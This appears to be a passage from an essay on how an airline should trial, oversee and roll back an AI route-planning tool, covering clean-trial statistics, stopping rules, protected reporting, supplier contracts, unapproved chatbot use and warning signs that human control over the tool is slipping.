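After each update, the airline can run the new version on, say, 5,000 stored flights, including every flight on which the tool has made a serious mistake. If the new version changes 150 routes, dispatchers need to examine only those. A short period of shadow operation should follow, because stored flights can't expose every problem. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study whose title quotes engineers as having "no idea how models will behave in production until production".

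### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the tool makes no dangerous suggestion in n independent cases. If its true rate of dangerous suggestions is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean cases, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. Alaska operates roughly 1,500 flights a day, according to Rose. If the tool suggested a new route for 64% of them, a rate of 0.3% would mean nearly three dangerous suggestions a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the airline would need 300,000 clean cases, or just over ten months of shadow operation across all its flights. One dangerous suggestion among n cases would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

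The cases must also be independent, and flights on the same day often aren't. If 1,000 suggestions come from only ten stormy days, and the tool's suggestions for any one storm tend to be all right or all wrong, the airline has closer to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Disasters are far too rare for this method. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to driverless cars.

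The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles, but they have been involved in fatal crashes, so the 275-million-mile figure, which assumes no deaths, doesn't apply to them.

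An airline has even less chance of proving safety this way. To show that a tool causes fewer than one fatal crash in 10 million flights, an airline the size of Alaska Airlines would need 30 million flights without a fatal crash, which would take about 55 years.

An operator therefore needs other evidence. GlobalSpec lists the RAND report's suggestions, which include simulators, accelerated tests, mathematical models and pilot studies. An airline can replay its worst storms and equipment failures from the past 20 years to test the tool on hard cases without waiting for new ones. It can also count warning events, such as routes that pass too close to a storm, because these happen often enough to reveal a trend.

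Independent safeguards help too. Suppose one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerous, ordinary software with fixed rules misses 1% of the dangerous ones, and dispatchers miss half of those. Then one suggestion in 200,000 would be dangerous and go uncaught. But that figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If the AI, the fixed rules and the dispatcher all rely on the same wrong forecast, the true figure could be much closer to one in 1,000.

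### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end or pause a trial. For example, the airline could plant 50 bad routes among the tool's normal suggestions, with a safeguard to stop any that dispatchers accept from reaching an aircraft. It would pause the trial if dispatchers caught fewer than 35. If their true catch rate is 80%, this rule would pause the trial unnecessarily about 3% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time if the rate is only 60%.

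Managers need to set the rule for passing before they see the results, because otherwise they can keep trying until the tool passes. A tool that makes a dangerous suggestion once in 200 cases has a 22% chance of making none in 300 cases. If managers can blame a failed trial on unusual weather and run another, up to three in all, its chance of passing rises to 53%. They can also move on before a trial ends, as the FAA did with its SMART traffic tool, according to Ryan.

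There is good evidence from medicine that such rules can work. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave certain drugs to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting to save lives. In 1989, an independent board monitoring a trial stopped two of the drugs because more than twice as many patients had died on them as on a placebo. The board could act on deaths because they were common among these patients. Deaths are much rarer in aviation, so an airline would have to base its rule on planted errors and near misses.

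A rule can also stop the trial of a good tool, which costs the airline some weeks of savings. The airline can restart the trial once someone other than the manager responsible for the launch has explained the result.

### Who can say no

A safety officer who reports to the head of operations may have to challenge the person who promised savings from AI. Direct access to the board gives the officer another way to raise concerns. International shipping rules introduced after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster use a similar idea, requiring each company to name someone ashore with direct access to its top management.

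Boeing's experience suggests that access to the board helps only if the right information gets there. Its board had no aircraft safety committee before the 737 MAX crashes. It created one in 2019, but a door plug still blew out in 2024 because bolts were missing. At Waymo, by contrast, internal committees took cars off freeways in 2026. These two cases don't show how much a safety officer's position reduces accidents.

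A manager who will lose a bonus for missing a launch date has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably. Drug approvals offer indirect evidence that deadlines affect safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved by the US drug regulator just before its deadlines were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The regulator's staff disputed the analysis, which concerned official deadlines, not bonuses. An airline should also avoid paying dispatchers for accepting the tool's routes, or managers for having few incident reports, since both groups can improve their figures without improving safety.

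Protected reporting lets staff admit mistakes without punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law gave them this protection, and more than 900 in the year after. The increase is strong evidence that protection leads staff to report more problems, though it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. For an AI tool, the most valuable report may be one in which a dispatcher admits accepting a route without reading it, which few people would do if they could lose their licence for it.

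### Keeping a way back

To keep dispatchers able to work without the tool, an airline could have them plan one shift in 20 unaided. Alaska estimates that Flyways saves a million gallons of fuel a year, so it would give up about 50,000 gallons a year by doing this. In return, it would learn how well dispatchers perform alone and get a fairer comparison for measuring the savings.

Dispatchers should mainly practise judgement. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew seemed to keep more of these skills. The study was small and didn't test a training programme,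 so it is a better guide to what dispatchers should practise than to how often.

The supplier also affects whether the airline can reverse a change. A contract should give the airline records of failures, including those at other customers, notice of every change, and the right to keep the previous version for a while. The need for these terms became clear in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software but received the faulty file anyway, because CrowdStrike treated it as data rather than as a new version. CrowdStrike later gave customers more control over such files. Although the fault was not in a machine-learning model, a contract for an AI tool should likewise cover changes to its data and model as well as to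 its code.

Small airlines may not be able to get these terms on their own. Alaska was in a strong position as the first airline to adopt Flyways, but a later customer may have to accept a standard contract. Several small airlines could negotiate together, or a regulator could require the terms for all airlines.

### AI that nobody approved

Staff may also use AI that the airline never assessed. A dispatcher short of time might paste several weather reports into a public chatbot and ask for a summary. If the summary leaves out a line of thunderstorms and the dispatcher chooses a bad route as a result, the airline's records will show only the dispatcher's choice. Two colleagues who are supposed to check each other's work might even consult the same chatbot.

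Wilkens (2026) writes in *Think Your Trucking Fleet Isn't Using Much AI?*, which is mainly about protecting truck fleets' data, that unapproved use often means the company's own tools don't meet a need. A ban alone leaves that need unmet and gives staff a reason to hide their AI use. The airline could instead provide an approved tool for summaries, forbid unapproved tools in decisions about flights, and let staff report past use without punishment. The Danish result is a reason to expect more reports if staff aren't punished, although those controllers were reporting mistakes rather than the use of forbidden software.

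Training matters as well, but only 23% of companies in the earlier shipping survey provided any on AI (Yagnamurthy, 2025, *Why 81% of Maritime Companies Are Piloting AI*). Matt Liotta of FlyExclusive told a conference in Miami that people who send a colleague something copied from AI must be ready to "own it" (Aviation International News). This rule is sensible for office work, but it does little to help a captain who receives a bad summary in flight.

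### Sharing failures with rivals

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to send their reports to the agency that could punish them.

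American airlines now share much more safety data. Higgins, in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, unions and government formed in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety. Analysts combine anonymous reports with data recorded on ordinary flights, so they can spot a hazard, such as aircraft approaching a certain runway too fast, before it causes a crash. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80% in ten years, and the risk fell by 83%, though better aircraft and training also contributed. Sharing data works only if somebody acts on it, which the FAA failed to do before the 2025 collision near Reagan National.

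Robotaxi companies share very little beyond what the law requires. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of companies developing self-driving cars. The employees saw the benefits of sharing, and one complained that it was wasteful for so many companies to collect the same data on the same streets around San Francisco. They thought companies could solve the privacy problems, for instance by blurring faces. Their main worry was that rivals could learn from crash data how their sensors and software work, where their cars fail and who might be legally responsible. Twelve people can't represent the whole industry, but their reasons are consistent with how little the companies share.

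Airlines have less to lose from sharing safety information because they mostly fly the same models of aircraft. An airline can warn others about a dangerous landing approach without giving away its product, whereas a robotaxi company's product is its driving software. Airlines also rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, while Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers to win the public's trust.

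Robotaxi companies could use a common virtual test platform, as Sandhaus and colleagues suggest, to share dangerous scenarios without sharing their recordings. One company could add a scene in which a truck hides half a school bus, and the others could test their software on it without learning how the first company's car responded.

AI tools for airlines fall somewhere between these cases. Delta and United also use Air Space Intelligence's software, according to Rose, so a fault that Alaska finds may affect them too. The airlines could share reports of bad advice much as they share other safety reports, unless their contracts treat the supplier's failures as trade secrets. An airline that builds its own tool would have more reason not to share such reports.

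### Signs that control is slipping

Most warning signs also have an innocent explanation, so the safety officer needs a way to tell the difference.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers accept nearly all the advice | The tool has become very good | Whether they still catch planted errors |
| Checks take less and less time | The display has become easier to read | Whether hard routes still take longer than easy ones |
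| Managers waive the same safety condition repeatedly | The condition is badly designed | Whether anyone has proposed a better one |
| Managers announce an expansion before the trial ends | The results are already clear | Whether bad results could still stop it |
| Staff stop reporting AI errors | The tool makes fewer errors | Whether the logs contain errors that nobody reported |
| Flights run late whenever the tool is off | The tool saves a lot of time | Whether dispatchers can still plan safely without it |

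Waivers can add up because each one can look reasonable on its own. A manager may skip one month's planted-error test because of a storm and the next month's because of holidays. If this continued for six months, the airline would have no recent measurement of how much bad advice its dispatchers catch. It could prevent this by making every waiver expire after 30 days and requiring the board to approve a second one.

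When several signs appear together, the airline should return to the previous stage while it investigates. This requires enough dispatchers on each shift who can plan without the tool, so the airline should set a minimum before it expands the tool's use and keep to it when managers look for savings.
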